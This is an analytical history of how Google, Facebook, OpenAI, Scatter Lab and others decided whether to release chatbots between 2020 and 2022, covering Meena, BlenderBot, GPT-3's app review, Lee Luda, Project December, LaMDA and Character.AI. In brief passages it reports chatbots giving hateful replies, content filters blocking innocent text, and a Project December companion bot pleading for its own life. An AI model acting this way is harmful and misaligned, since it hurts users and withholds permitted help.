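Google announced its chatbot Meena in January 2020 but did not release it, citing concerns about safety and bias. In April, Facebook, now Meta, published BlenderBot in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion weights. Anyone could download all three models, the code for fine-tuning and testing them, and a chat script with a built-in safety filter.

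Like DialoGPT, BlenderBot was first trained on Reddit comments, in this case 1.5 billion of them. Facebook's researchers then fine-tuned it on four smaller sets of conversations written by crowdworkers, one each for keeping up a personality, responding with empathy, discussing facts from Wikipedia, and mixing these skills.

Roller, Dinan and colleagues could not talk to Meena, so in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) they compared BlenderBot with it using conversations that Google had published. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version of BlenderBot, starting with "Hi!" and lasting at least 14 turns. Human judges then saw one complete conversation from each system and chose which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation and which sounded more human.

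| Version of BlenderBot | Preferred for a long conversation, against Meena | Sounded more human, against Meena |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion weights | 75% to 25% | 65% to 35% |
| 9.4 billion weights | 67% to 33% | 66% to 34% |
| 2.7 billion weights, no minimum reply length | 50% to 50% | 46% to 54% |

The last row matters most for interpreting the others. Roller and colleagues had forced BlenderBot to write at least 20 tokens per reply, and when they removed this rule, its lead disappeared. With the rule, its replies averaged 21 tokens, about twice as long as Meena's. Users seem to like longer replies, so this was a real improvement. But it came from a decoder setting that Google could easily have changed, so it doesn't show that Facebook had the better underlying model.

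Meena's conversations were also with Google employees who knew which bot it was, while BlenderBot's were with crowdworkers. Google had removed some toxic conversations before publishing its logs, and Roller and colleagues warned that this might have affected the result. *LEGOEval* (2021), which describes a tool for running such tests, repeated the comparison, and BlenderBot won by 72% to 28% and 68% to 32%. This confirms that judges prefer BlenderBot's conversations, but not that Google's logs represented Meena fairly.

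Judges preferred BlenderBot in 49% of comparisons with conversations between Google employees, compared with 28% for Meena. Roller and colleagues explicitly declined to conclude that they had almost solved conversation. Short chats between strangers rarely go beyond pets and hobbies, and the bot was good at changing the subject. It used the phrase "do you have" 110 times in its 100 conversations, compared with 6 times in the same amount of human conversation. The researchers also found it easy to provoke the bot into making factual errors.

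Their case for openness was mainly scientific. They argued that releasing a model was the most reliable way to let others see what it could do, and complained that Google had withheld the Meena model, its test questions and the wording Google gave its raters. They also hoped that other researchers would help with safety problems that Facebook had not solved. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) shows the scientific benefit. It studied the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot because Meena was unavailable.

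The safety evidence behind the release was thin, however. Roller and colleagues measured unsafe replies only in their smallest model. An automatic classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies to Reddit comments before fine-tuning and 9.5% afterwards, compared with 18.5% of the human replies. In friendlier conversations, fine-tuning reduced the rate from 12.1% to 1.6%. Roller and colleagues reported no such figures for the larger versions and did not say what rate would have been too high for release. Google judged its chatbot unsafe to share, while Facebook judged that sharing a comparable one would make chatbots safer, and neither company gave a number that could have settled the disagreement.

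### What withholding achieves when a rival publishes

Google's decision to withhold Meena kept chatbots of similar quality from researchers and skilled abusers for about three months at most. Microsoft delayed these groups by nine weeks at most when it left out its decoder. If the aim was to prevent anyone from having such a system, one lab could not achieve it alone.

Withholding a chatbot can still limit how many people use it. BlenderBot's users had to install software and have suitable hardware, and Microsoft listed a graphics card with at least 12 gigabytes of memory as a requirement for its DialoGPT code. These requirements excluded most of the public in 2020. Meena would have reached children, people in distress and many others who would never download a model if Google had put it in its search engine or on its phones. Facebook's release did not expose those people to the same risk,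 so Google still had reason to be cautious.

A delay is also valuable if someone uses the time to study the model. OpenAI set a schedule for releasing GPT-2, gave the larger versions to outside researchers and published their findings. Microsoft and Google could study their chatbots internally, but outsiders learned much less from those delays. Waiting always benefits the lab itself, because people blame a chatbot's worst replies on whoever put it online.

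### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In June OpenAI opened an API to selected developers. It had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but it did not publish the weights of any version of GPT-3.

OpenAI gave three reasons for the choice when it announced the API. It wanted to earn money from the technology to pay for its research, including its work on safety and policy. It also argued that the model was too big for most organisations to run, so hosted access would help small businesses more than a download. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, far more than any single graphics card of the time could hold. Finally, OpenAI could not predict what people would do with the model, and an API would let it respond to misuse by cutting off access.

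The safety argument addressed the main flaw in GPT-2's release, which was that OpenAI could not undo any stage. An API also let OpenAI set conditions for particular products, and the company soon wrote rules for chatbots built on GPT-3.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold GPT-3, which makes it hard to tell how much safety counted. In September 2020 it licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, so it was willing to give a paying partner deeper access to the technology. Its treatment of the two models fits either motive. It gave away GPT-2 with the detection problem unsolved, when it had no product to sell, and kept GPT-3 once it had one. But GPT-3 also wrote much more convincingly, and OpenAI had said in 2019 that better text would make misuse more likely.

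## Lee Luda and the rules for chatbots built on GPT-3, 2020 to 2021

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020 and suspended it about three weeks later. In September 2021 OpenAI cut off Project December, a website where people could chat with imitations of anyone they chose. Both developers were small and came under outside pressure, Scatter Lab from South Korea's privacy regulator and Project December's developer from OpenAI, which supplied his language model.

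### Luda's launch and suspension

Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female university student. The Korea Times (2021) reported that it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. Complaints about hateful replies soon followed. The Star's *South Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* (2021) lists sexual minorities, disabled people and the #MeToo movement among the targets.

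Scatter Lab announced the suspension on 11 January and shut Luda down the next day, according to Vice's *AI Chatbot Shut Down After Learning to Talk Like a Racist Asshole* (2021). The company apologised for Luda's remarks and for a "lack of communication" about its use of data.

The second apology was about where Luda's sentences came from. Scatter Lab ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed the emotions in people's conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that the company had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 users. Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The apps probably also took in messages from people who had never installed them, because each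 conversation included at least one other person.

Scatter Lab gave Luda a database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written to other people. Luda replied to users by sending one of these messages, whereas GPT-3 composes its replies word by word.

Every possible reply existed before launch, which in principle made Luda easier to check than Tay. But reading the replies one by one would not have been enough, because a reply's meaning can depend on the message it answers. "I can't stand them" is harmless in a conversation about mosquitoes but hateful in answer to a question about a minority. Scatter Lab needed to test replies together with the messages that might prompt them, and it could not test every message because users can type anything.

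### What the law decided and what the company chose

Scatter Lab at first said there was "no legal issue" with how it had obtained consent, The Asia Business Daily reported. Users accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development" when they logged in to its apps. The commission ruled that this was not explicit consent, because the phrase gave users no reason to expect that their private messages would be used in a chatbot.

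It also found that from October 2019 to January 2021 Scatter Lab had posted 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, along with AI models, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations, and revealed people's gender and relationships. Scatter Lab also faced accusations of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent. Its services did not check users' ages.

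On 28 April 2021, about 100 days after opening its investigation, the commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. It imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (US$92,900) and issued corrective orders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The penalties were about 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company had used. The finding on consent probably hurt Scatter Lab more, since it meant the company could not simply switch Luda back on with the same data.

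Scatter Lab announced that it was suspending Lee Luda a day before the commission opened its investigation, while users were complaining and the press was covering the story, so the law did not cause the suspension. All eight violations in the ruling concerned personal data, not hate speech. The same Act would have permitted an equally hateful chatbot trained on text the company had obtained properly.

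Scatter Lab set its own condition for Luda's language. The Next Web (2021) reported that the company planned to bring the bot back after "fixing the weaknesses and improving the service", which was as vague as Microsoft's condition for Tay's return. When Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in 2022, the law limited what data the company could use, but the company still decided how often the bot could offend people.

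The legal threshold wasn't clear in advance either. The commission's chairman, Jong-in Yoon, said that "even the experts did not agree" about the case, the first in which the commission punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. Scatter Lab learned how the Act applied to training data only after 750,000 people had used its chatbot, while later developers in South Korea could read the ruling before they launched.

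### OpenAI's review of apps

OpenAI had to approve every app built on the GPT-3 API before it went live. An app counted as live once it served more than five people, including the developer's colleagues, according to Packt's *Going live*. Anyone who went live without approval could lose access immediately, and perhaps permanently. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, advised developers to read the guidelines before spending much time on an app, because OpenAI judged apps case by case.

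In its review form, OpenAI asked developers for a video of their app responding to several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. Developers also had to state how much text a user could enter and how much the model could return. They listed their precautions, such as content filters, human checks, monitoring, and notices that a machine had written the text. OpenAI usually replied within two business days.

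The form would have exposed a developer who had taken no precautions. But it was a weak test of how an app would behave in public, because developers chose the inappropriate input and could pick one their app handled well.

OpenAI set stricter rules for chatbots than for most apps. Developers quoted the guidelines in *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI banned flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots outright. A general friendship bot faced a "very high bar", and its developer might have to show that it could reliably keep to a few named topics. One developer was planning a bot that could discuss anything, and a respondent with the username Adam-OpenAI told him that "open-ended chatbots are a disallowed use case". After other users pointed out that the written rules allowed exceptions, the respondent described the bar as high. The developer asked for the success criteria,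 but nobody in the thread gave him a score or a test.

Another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, quotes OpenAI's reasons from its documentation. A chatbot might give a wrong answer in a medical emergency, spread prejudice, or encourage self-harm. A developer replied that a character in a game posed little risk of this kind, and that the ban on romance protected OpenAI from bad publicity. He also complained that the rules had changed halfway through his project and now excluded it. Another developer supported OpenAI's caution, saying that his team had built a GPT-3 chatbot without content filters and that it repeatedly told him using a racist word was not racist.

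### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, opened Project December in the summer of 2020, using a borrowed credential for GPT-3's test programme. For $5, users could talk to ready-made characters, including a friendly companion called Samantha, or create their own by writing a short description and one sample line of speech. Rohrer's program sent these to GPT-3 along with the conversation so far, and GPT-3 continued the text. The program then removed unwanted material, such as GPT-3's guess at what the user would say next.

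In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used the site to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier. He talked to the bot through the night and broke down in tears. The San Francisco Chronicle told his story in July 2021, and Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* reprints it with comments by Jason Fagone, who wrote it. Barbeau always knew that he was talking to software, and Fagone believed the chats had eased his guilt. Pereira's sister Amanda doubted that this was a healthy way to grieve and asked, "What happens if the A.I. isn't accessible any more?"

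OpenAI warned Rohrer that he would have to change the service or close it. In an interview on the podcast CodeNewbie, he said the company wanted him to monitor and record conversations and flag some of them. This is his account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's review form, which listed monitoring among the expected precautions.

Rohrer called the recording a gross violation of privacy. He normally didn't look at his users' conversations, and people told these bots things they might not tell anyone else. He also thought adults should decide for themselves what to type into their own computers, and compared OpenAI to "morality police". He said OpenAI worried that a depressed user might ask a bot whether to commit suicide and be told to go ahead. He agreed that this would be horrible, but scoffed at the company's other example, a user who asks a bot how to vote.

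The worry about suicide was reasonable for this service. Barbeau had suffered from anxiety and depression as well as grief. Rohrer had also designed the bots to run down and die, partly to limit his costs, and a dying Samantha had once begged Barbeau to save its life, which disturbed him. Rohrer's objection was also reasonable, because Scatter Lab had shown a few months earlier what could happen to a large store of intimate conversations. A filter that checked each message and kept no record would have partly addressed both concerns, though it could not have shown OpenAI how a conversation developed over several weeks.

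Gadgets 360 (2021) reported that OpenAI ended Rohrer's access after he refused to install an automated monitoring tool. On 1 September 2021 he posted the company's email on Twitter and called it Samantha's "death sentence". Ten days later he alleged that OpenAI was searching developers' prompts for the name Samantha and closing the accounts that used it.

Amanda's question was apt, because the GPT-3 version of Samantha was now unavailable even to Rohrer. Closing a companion chatbot can hurt people who have become attached to it, so a supplier that cuts one off to protect users should consider that harm too. OpenAI could not close the website, however. Rohrer had already connected it to GPT-J, an open competitor to GPT-3 from the research group EleutherAI.

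### How OpenAI relaxed its rules

OpenAI removed most of its advance checks over the following 14 months. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) and its November 2021 announcement describe the main steps.

| Date | Change for developers |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2021 | OpenAI added detailed requirements for particular kinds of app |
| 15 November 2021 | It added guidelines on what content the models could generate |
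| 18 November 2021 | It ended the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could start experimenting at once |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers still had to submit an app but no longer had to wait for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | They no longer had to register an app at all |

OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards for the end of the waiting list, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter. It still reviewed apps before launch. It also banned adult content because its systems could not reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones. AI Dungeon, a text adventure built partly on GPT-3, had run into the same difficulty in April. Its developer added a filter against sexual content involving minors, and players posted many examples of innocent text that it had blocked, according to the games scholar Alex Mitchell.

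OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had limited the length of generated text because it feared long pieces of disinformation, but a pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on violations. The company had caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3, some of them to promote dubious medical products or act out racist fantasies, uses that had featured less in its early planning.

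These findings justified dropping the length limits, but they are weaker support for ending advance review. OpenAI published no rate of violations before or after the change, so outsiders could not tell whether monitoring live apps caught as many violations as checking them beforehand. Monitoring also finds a harmful chatbot only after people have started using it.

OpenAI dropped its registration requirement three weeks before it released ChatGPT, which could discuss almost anything with anyone. OpenAI needed nobody's approval to release it, but an outside developer who proposed such a chatbot in 2021 would have faced a very high bar for approval and might have been told that OpenAI did not allow it.

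### A law compared with a supplier's terms

South Korea's privacy law applied to Scatter Lab regardless of what its rivals did. If another company had launched a better chatbot in February 2021, the phrase "New Service Development" would still not have counted as consent. Scatter Lab could not negotiate the rule away or choose another regulator while it operated in South Korea.

OpenAI could change its rules at will, and its changelog records nine revisions between February 2021 and November 2022. Some tightened the rules and others loosened them. A developer could lose months of work because of a new rule or a reviewer's judgement. There is little sign that rivals forced OpenAI to relax its rules, which it finished doing before ChatGPT set off a race. But the company earned money when developers used its models, so it had a commercial reason to remove restrictions as well as a safety reason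 to keep them.

OpenAI's rules covered harms that the privacy law did not, such as a companion bot distressing a lonely user. Until late 2022, OpenAI could also apply its rules before an app reached the public, whereas the Korean commission could only punish Scatter Lab afterwards. But a supplier's rules bind only those who need its model, and fewer people need it as others publish comparable models.

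## Google's refusals to release Meena and LaMDA, 2020 to 2022

Google built two of the most capable chatbots of the period and kept both from the public. It announced Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA, a much larger successor, in May 2021. Executives repeatedly turned down requests from the chatbots' engineers for some form of release. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, Google let a few outsiders try LaMDA, but only on set tasks.

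Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who had wanted to build chatbots since childhood. Google encouraged employees to spend a fifth of their time on work of their own choosing, and De Freitas persuaded many colleagues to spend theirs on his chatbot. He also asked them for their shares of time on Google's AI chips, Noam Shazeer recalled in *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), an interview on the podcast No Priors. Shazeer had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. He joined the project and helped turn Meena into LaMDA.

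### Requests and refusals

The main source on Google's internal decisions is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business. Its reporters relied heavily on unnamed people, and De Freitas and Shazeer declined to be interviewed.

| Date | Proposal | What Google did | Who gives this account |
|---|---|---|---|
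| January 2020 | A research demo of Meena | Declined to offer one, but said it might publish the weights | Google |
| 2020 | A limited release of Meena, like GPT-2's | Refused, citing its AI Principles | Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager |
| 2020 or 2021 | Access for outside researchers | Refused | Unnamed people |
| From 2020 | Use in Google Assistant | Allowed experiments but launched nothing | Unnamed people |
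| May 2021 | A presentation of LaMDA at Google's annual conference | Played two recorded conversations | Google, with unnamed people on the preparations |
| By late 2021 | A public demo | Refused | Unnamed people |
| May 2022 | A release of LaMDA at that year's conference | Considered it, then decided against it | Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired |
| August 2022 | AI Test Kitchen, an app with restricted demos | Opened it to small groups | Google |

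The requests for a limited release and for researcher access may be one request that people described differently, since OpenAI had also given researchers early access to GPT-2. Nemade worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so he can't confirm the later refusals. A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and confirmed that the company had barred wider releases, for various reasons he didn't specify.

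Google had good evidence of Meena's quality when it announced the model. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply in about 100 conversations made sense and whether it was specific, and Google averaged the two percentages. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people. Across eight versions of Meena, higher scores correlated closely with lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A computer can calculate perplexity, so the team could estimate whether a change improved conversation without using human raters. Google withheld the demo because of concerns about safety and bias, but Adiwardana and Luong published no measure of either. Google also never published the weights, even after Facebook released the comparable BlenderBot that April.

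De Freitas, whose full name is Daniel De Freitas Adiwardana, signed that announcement as Adiwardana. If Nemade is right that the team wanted a release, De Freitas was explaining a decision he disagreed with. The announcement is therefore good evidence of Google's official position in 2020, but poor evidence that the people who knew Meena best thought it too dangerous to share.

De Freitas and Shazeer also wanted their chatbot in Google Assistant, the voice program on Google's phones and home speakers. More than 500 million people used Assistant each month, mostly for simple tasks such as checking the weather. 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* argues that Assistant suited LaMDA better than search did, because people expect less accuracy from it. But a home speaker reads out one answer and shows no sources, so its owner has little chance to notice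 a mistake. With so many users, even a low failure rate would also have produced many failures. If each user had received ten LaMDA replies a month and one reply in 100,000 had been harmful, Assistant would have given 50,000 harmful replies a month.

At the May 2021 conference, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, which let Google choose what the audience saw. Researchers had prepared them only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai, according to people briefed on the matter. The Next Web (2021) reported that Pichai promised the model met Google's "incredibly high standards on fairness, accuracy, safety, and privacy". That is hard to reconcile with executives telling the team that its chatbot fell short on safety and fairness. Google may have had a stricter standard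 for releasing a model than for developing one, but it did not say so.

### The Gebru and Lemoine disputes

Two public disputes with employees made releasing a chatbot more awkward for Google. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. In late 2020 she said Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In May 2021 it promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, and a week later Pichai presented LaMDA.

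The dispute made a bad reply from LaMDA more damaging to Google, though no more likely. Any racist remark from a public LaMDA would have looked like proof that Google had lost a researcher for being right. The dispute also made it harder for outsiders to trust Google's reviews, because the company was judging its own models and one of its best-known internal critics had gone.

Lemoine, who worked on Google's Responsible AI team, came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, with the thoughts and feelings of a human child. Google put him on leave in June 2022 after he published conversations with the model, and fired him that summer. It said his concerns lacked merit and that he had broken employment and data-security policies. Experts in the field also rejected his claim, according to 9to5Google's *Google engineer claims that its LaMDA conversation AI is ‘sentient,’ industry disagrees*.

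Lemoine later said that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea because his conclusions were causing controversy inside the company. He is the only source for this claim, which gives him a central part in the decision. Google did announce AI Test Kitchen at that conference, so if he is right, it must have been considering a broader release.

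If Lemoine, who worked on AI for Google, could become convinced that LaMDA had feelings, many ordinary users probably would too after a wider release. Thoppilan and colleagues had already written that people tend to attribute a personality to chatbots, even when they know they are talking to a machine. Fortune (2022) reported that Lemoine also said the chatbot held discriminatory views about some races and religions, and that the engineers were blind to such problems because too few of them had lived in poverty or in communities of colour. That complaint supported Google's stated reason for withholding the model.

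### AI Test Kitchen

Google compromised by letting outsiders use LaMDA for a few narrow purposes. Pichai announced the app, AI Test Kitchen, on 11 May 2022 and said that thousands of employees had already tested the model. He acknowledged that it "might still generate inaccurate, inappropriate, or offensive responses" (Pichai, 2022). *Understanding the world through language* (Ghahramani, 2022) said that access would open gradually to small groups. Quartz described the plan as invitation-only, for selected academics, researchers and policymakers. But when the app opened in the United States on 25 August, anyone there could request access (SiliconANGLE, *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app*, 2022).

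The first set had three demos. In one, users named a place and LaMDA described it. In another, they gave it a goal, which it broke into smaller tasks. The third was an open conversation about dogs, and if a user brought up another subject, such as cricket, LaMDA was supposed to steer back to dogs. Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

Google (2022) described its safety work when it extended the app to New Zealand that October. Its testers had tried to provoke LaMDA and found that it could still stereotype people by gender or cultural background. It also sometimes failed to answer messages containing certain terms, because it had trouble telling innocent uses from hostile ones. Microsoft's Zo had the same weakness. Google added filters for sexual, hateful, violent and illegal content and for personal information, and said these had reduced the risk without eliminating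 it.

The app shows that Google was willing to let outsiders use a chatbot it knew could give offensive replies, if the audience was small and the topics were narrow. Google could have offered Meena on similar terms in 2020, although LaMDA had better safeguards by 2022. The narrow topics also limited what Google could learn. Ratings from people chatting about dogs might help improve the model, but they are poor evidence of how LaMDA would answer someone who was suicidal or asking about a drug overdose.

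### The AI Principles as a release standard

Google's leaders cited the company's 2018 AI Principles when they rejected the limited release of Meena. Google wrote the principles after employees protested against its work on a military drone project, and described them as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. The seven principles cover social benefit, unfair bias, safety, accountability, privacy, scientific excellence and how people use the technology.

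The closest thing to a release rule in Google's AI Principles was a commitment to proceed where Google believed that the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". The principles did not define "substantially" or explain how to measure either side. On bias, Google promised to "seek to avoid" unjust impacts but set no limit on them. The safety principle allowed for testing in constrained environments, so the text did not rule out releasing something like AI Test Kitchen two years earlier.

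Rules this general could justify either releasing Meena or withholding it. A release to a few hundred researchers would probably have done little harm and might have helped the field find remedies for bias. But nobody had yet shown how to control the bias, so Google could also doubt that the benefits would substantially outweigh the harm.

In the principles, Google also said it would consider whether it was offering something unique or "more generally available" when judging a technology's uses. A rival's release could therefore justify Google's own, even if Google's model had not become any safer.

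### What Google measured in LaMDA

Google published much more about LaMDA's safety than it had about Meena's. Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA on 1,458 provocative turns and counted a reply as safe if, for each safety objective, at least two of three raters saw no breach.

Under this rule, a reply could count as safe even if all three raters objected to it. If one rater thought it was dangerous, another prejudiced, and the third misleading, then for each objective, two raters would still have seen no breach.

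LaMDA's safety objectives were strict. They ruled out slurs and instructions for violence, but also medical advice, financial advice and any position for or against a political candidate. People ask general-purpose assistants for such advice and opinions every day, and some helpful answers would count as unsafe.

| Model | Weights | Safe replies | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 billion | 84.8% | 45.0% |
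| Before fine-tuning | 8 billion | 87.5% | 47.1% |
| Before fine-tuning | 137 billion | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned for quality and safety only | 137 billion | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| Full LaMDA | 2 billion | 93.8% | 53.0% |
| Full LaMDA | 8 billion | 93.5% | 64.6% |
| Full LaMDA | 137 billion | 95.2% | 73.2% |

The largest LaMDA gave about 70 unsafe replies in the test, compared with about 175 from the same model before fine-tuning. The improvement came mostly from fine-tuning, and the full LaMDA with 2 billion weights was safer than the untuned model with 137 billion. The test used provocative messages, so ordinary users would presumably have seen a lower rate of unsafe replies.

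LaMDA did less well on groundedness. On a separate test of 784 turns, more than a quarter of its replies that made factual claims lacked support from a known source. In one sample conversation, LaMDA twice corrected a user who thought that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, but then said that Gagarin had brought back moon rocks. Google had reason to worry about such errors because its main business is helping people find information.

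LaMDA fell short of a fairly modest human standard on safety and groundedness. Thoppilan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to reply to some of the test messages, and had others rate those replies the same way as LaMDA's. The writers had instructions to be safe and accurate and could look things up, but had little training and no extra pay for good answers. Their results appear in the paper's charts but not in its table of scores.

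LaMDA's safety filter had a numerical cut-off for individual replies, which is easy to confuse with a threshold for releasing the model. If the model drafts three replies and predicts that their chances of being safe are 97%, 90% and 60%, a cut-off of 80% removes the last one, and the system chooses between the other two. A cut-off of 95% leaves only the first. Raising the cut-off stops more harmful replies but also discards more harmless ones. The 95.2% in the table is the share of replies that human raters judged safe after filtering. Even with both numbers, Google would still have to decide how many unsafe replies were too many for a public product.

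Thoppilan and colleagues set no minimum safety level for release. They suggested that different applications might need different levels, depending on their risks and benefits, and that developers could adjust the filter accordingly. That is sensible, since a medical adviser's mistakes can do more harm than a music recommender's. But without a required level for any application, the team had no published target, and outsiders could not tell whether 95.2% was close to enough.

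### Why Google refused

Google cited safety and fairness as its reasons long before ChatGPT put it under pressure to explain itself, and LaMDA's test results show that the problems were real. These concerns were strong grounds for keeping LaMDA out of half a billion people's phones and speakers, but much weaker grounds for refusing access to researchers, who would have known they were using an experimental model and could have helped Google find its faults.

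Shazeer blamed Google's concern for its image. In a conversation published in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang 2023), he said that he and De Freitas realised there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". Five months earlier, on the No Priors podcast, he gave a similar explanation but called it a guess. He was also running a start-up that competed with Google for users and staff, so it suited him to portray big companies as timid. Gizmodo reported that Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, themselves cited the risk to Google's reputation in December 2022, which is better evidence.

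Some observers suspected that Google was protecting its search revenue. Google's parent company took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from advertising around search. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on links and ads. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, made this argument in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*. A chatbot that summarised websites could also draw visitors away from publishers, many of whom were already in dispute with Google.

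Fear that a chatbot would replace search could explain why Google kept LaMDA out of search, but not why it refused to share Meena with researchers. Meena was good at puns and banter about television, and a research release would not have drawn people away from search. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that executives feared public demos could hurt the advertising business. That fear may have been about reputation, since an embarrassing chatbot could damage trust in Google's other products. No named insider has said that Google refused a release to stop a chatbot from replacing search.

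Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was blunter at Stanford University in December 2025, saying that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*). He also said that the company had underinvested in the technology and not taken it seriously enough. Brin had retired in 2019 and returned after the pandemic began (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work*), so he may have learned about the earliest refusals second-hand. He also knew by then how successful ChatGPT had been, which made Google's caution look worse than it had at the time.

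Shazeer's remark about underinvestment may explain Google's refusals better than his remark about fear. On the podcast, he described the decision as weighing a company's risk against its potential gain. If Google's leaders thought a chatbot was an amusing experiment, even a small chance of scandal was enough reason not to release it. They would have accepted more risk for something they expected to be worth billions.

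Google told its critics that there is a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day, and that it had to be more careful than smaller companies. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google research executive, made a similar point in November 2022, saying that the company had a stake in "dealing with information quality", Fortune reported. The groundedness results support this defence for Assistant and search, but not for a research release, because researchers were asking for the prototype.

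Google's concern for its reputation probably best explains the whole pattern. Researchers publish the faults they find, so a company worried about its image has reason to deny them access even when the danger to users is small. The same worry would favour showing recorded conversations at a conference and limiting a public demo to the topic of dogs. Concerns about safety and reputation overlapped, because LaMDA's faults made it embarrassing, and concern for its reputation probably made Google less tolerant of them.

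### Character.AI

Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay and keep working on LaMDA, according to people familiar with the matter, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. In 2022 the company released Character.AI, which let users talk to characters based on famous people, fictional heroes or stock types such as a psychologist, and create their own.

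Unlike Google, the founders had set out to build something and "launch as fast as we can", Shazeer told No Priors. He argued that a company making a medical chatbot had to move slowly because false information could hurt people, whereas "friends you can do really fast", because a friend was entertainment and making things up was a feature. He said he wanted to push the technology ahead immediately rather than wait five years to solve all its problems.

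That argument depends on people treating the characters as entertainment, and Shazeer already knew that many did not. He said in April 2023 that a lot of users were lonely or troubled and needed someone to talk to. Some posted that a video game character was their new therapist. He thought this emotional support was "terrific", and it may well have helped some of them. But bad advice can hurt a person who relies on a character as a therapist, even if the company calls the product entertainment.

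People who sent a message on a given day spent an average of about two hours on the site. LaMDA's safety test would not have shown whether this was good for them, because raters judged one reply at a time. A character could pass every such test while a teenager using it gradually withdrew from family and friends. Thoppilan and colleagues, who included De Freitas and Shazeer, had acknowledged that their method missed slow harms such as users becoming dependent on the chatbot.

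Investors put $150 million into the company and valued it at $1 billion. In August 2024 Google rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues, Tubefilter reported. Shazeer told Fast Company that Google had developed much of the technology behind large language models and that bringing it back to Google was "the right thing to do".

Character.AI was also sued over the death of a 14-year-old, and by October 2026 it had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors. The company was bankrupt by then, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). It had also struggled to earn enough money, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. In the United States, bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and families with unpaid claims or settlements have to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

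The lawsuits are allegations and do not prove that the chatbot caused any of the deaths, but they show that Google's reviewers had to consider a danger more serious than embarrassment. They are not evidence that Google foresaw this particular danger, because its published objections to Meena and LaMDA concerned bias, harmful content and false statements much more than attachment.

### When the builders can leave

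Google kept its model weights, its training data and the thousands of rated conversations it had used to make LaMDA safer, but De Freitas and Shazeer could still use what they knew to build another chatbot. They needed investors, staff and computing power to start again, but the cost was manageable. Shazeer said in September 2023 that the model then running Character.AI had taken about $2 million of computing to train the year before, and that the company could probably train it again for $500,000. As training gets cheaper, a lab gains less time by withholding a model from the public if its engineers are free to build another.

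The refusals still delayed a public chatbot from this team by about two years and limited its audience. Character.AI had millions of daily users by September 2023, while Google Assistant had hundreds of millions of monthly users in 2020.

When the engineers left Google, the decision to release a chatbot passed to a new company with much less to lose. Google had a famous name, a huge advertising business and staff whose job was to raise objections, while the new company had no reputation to protect and needed users quickly. If Google had held back mainly out of fear for its brand, the engineers no longer faced that restraint after they left.

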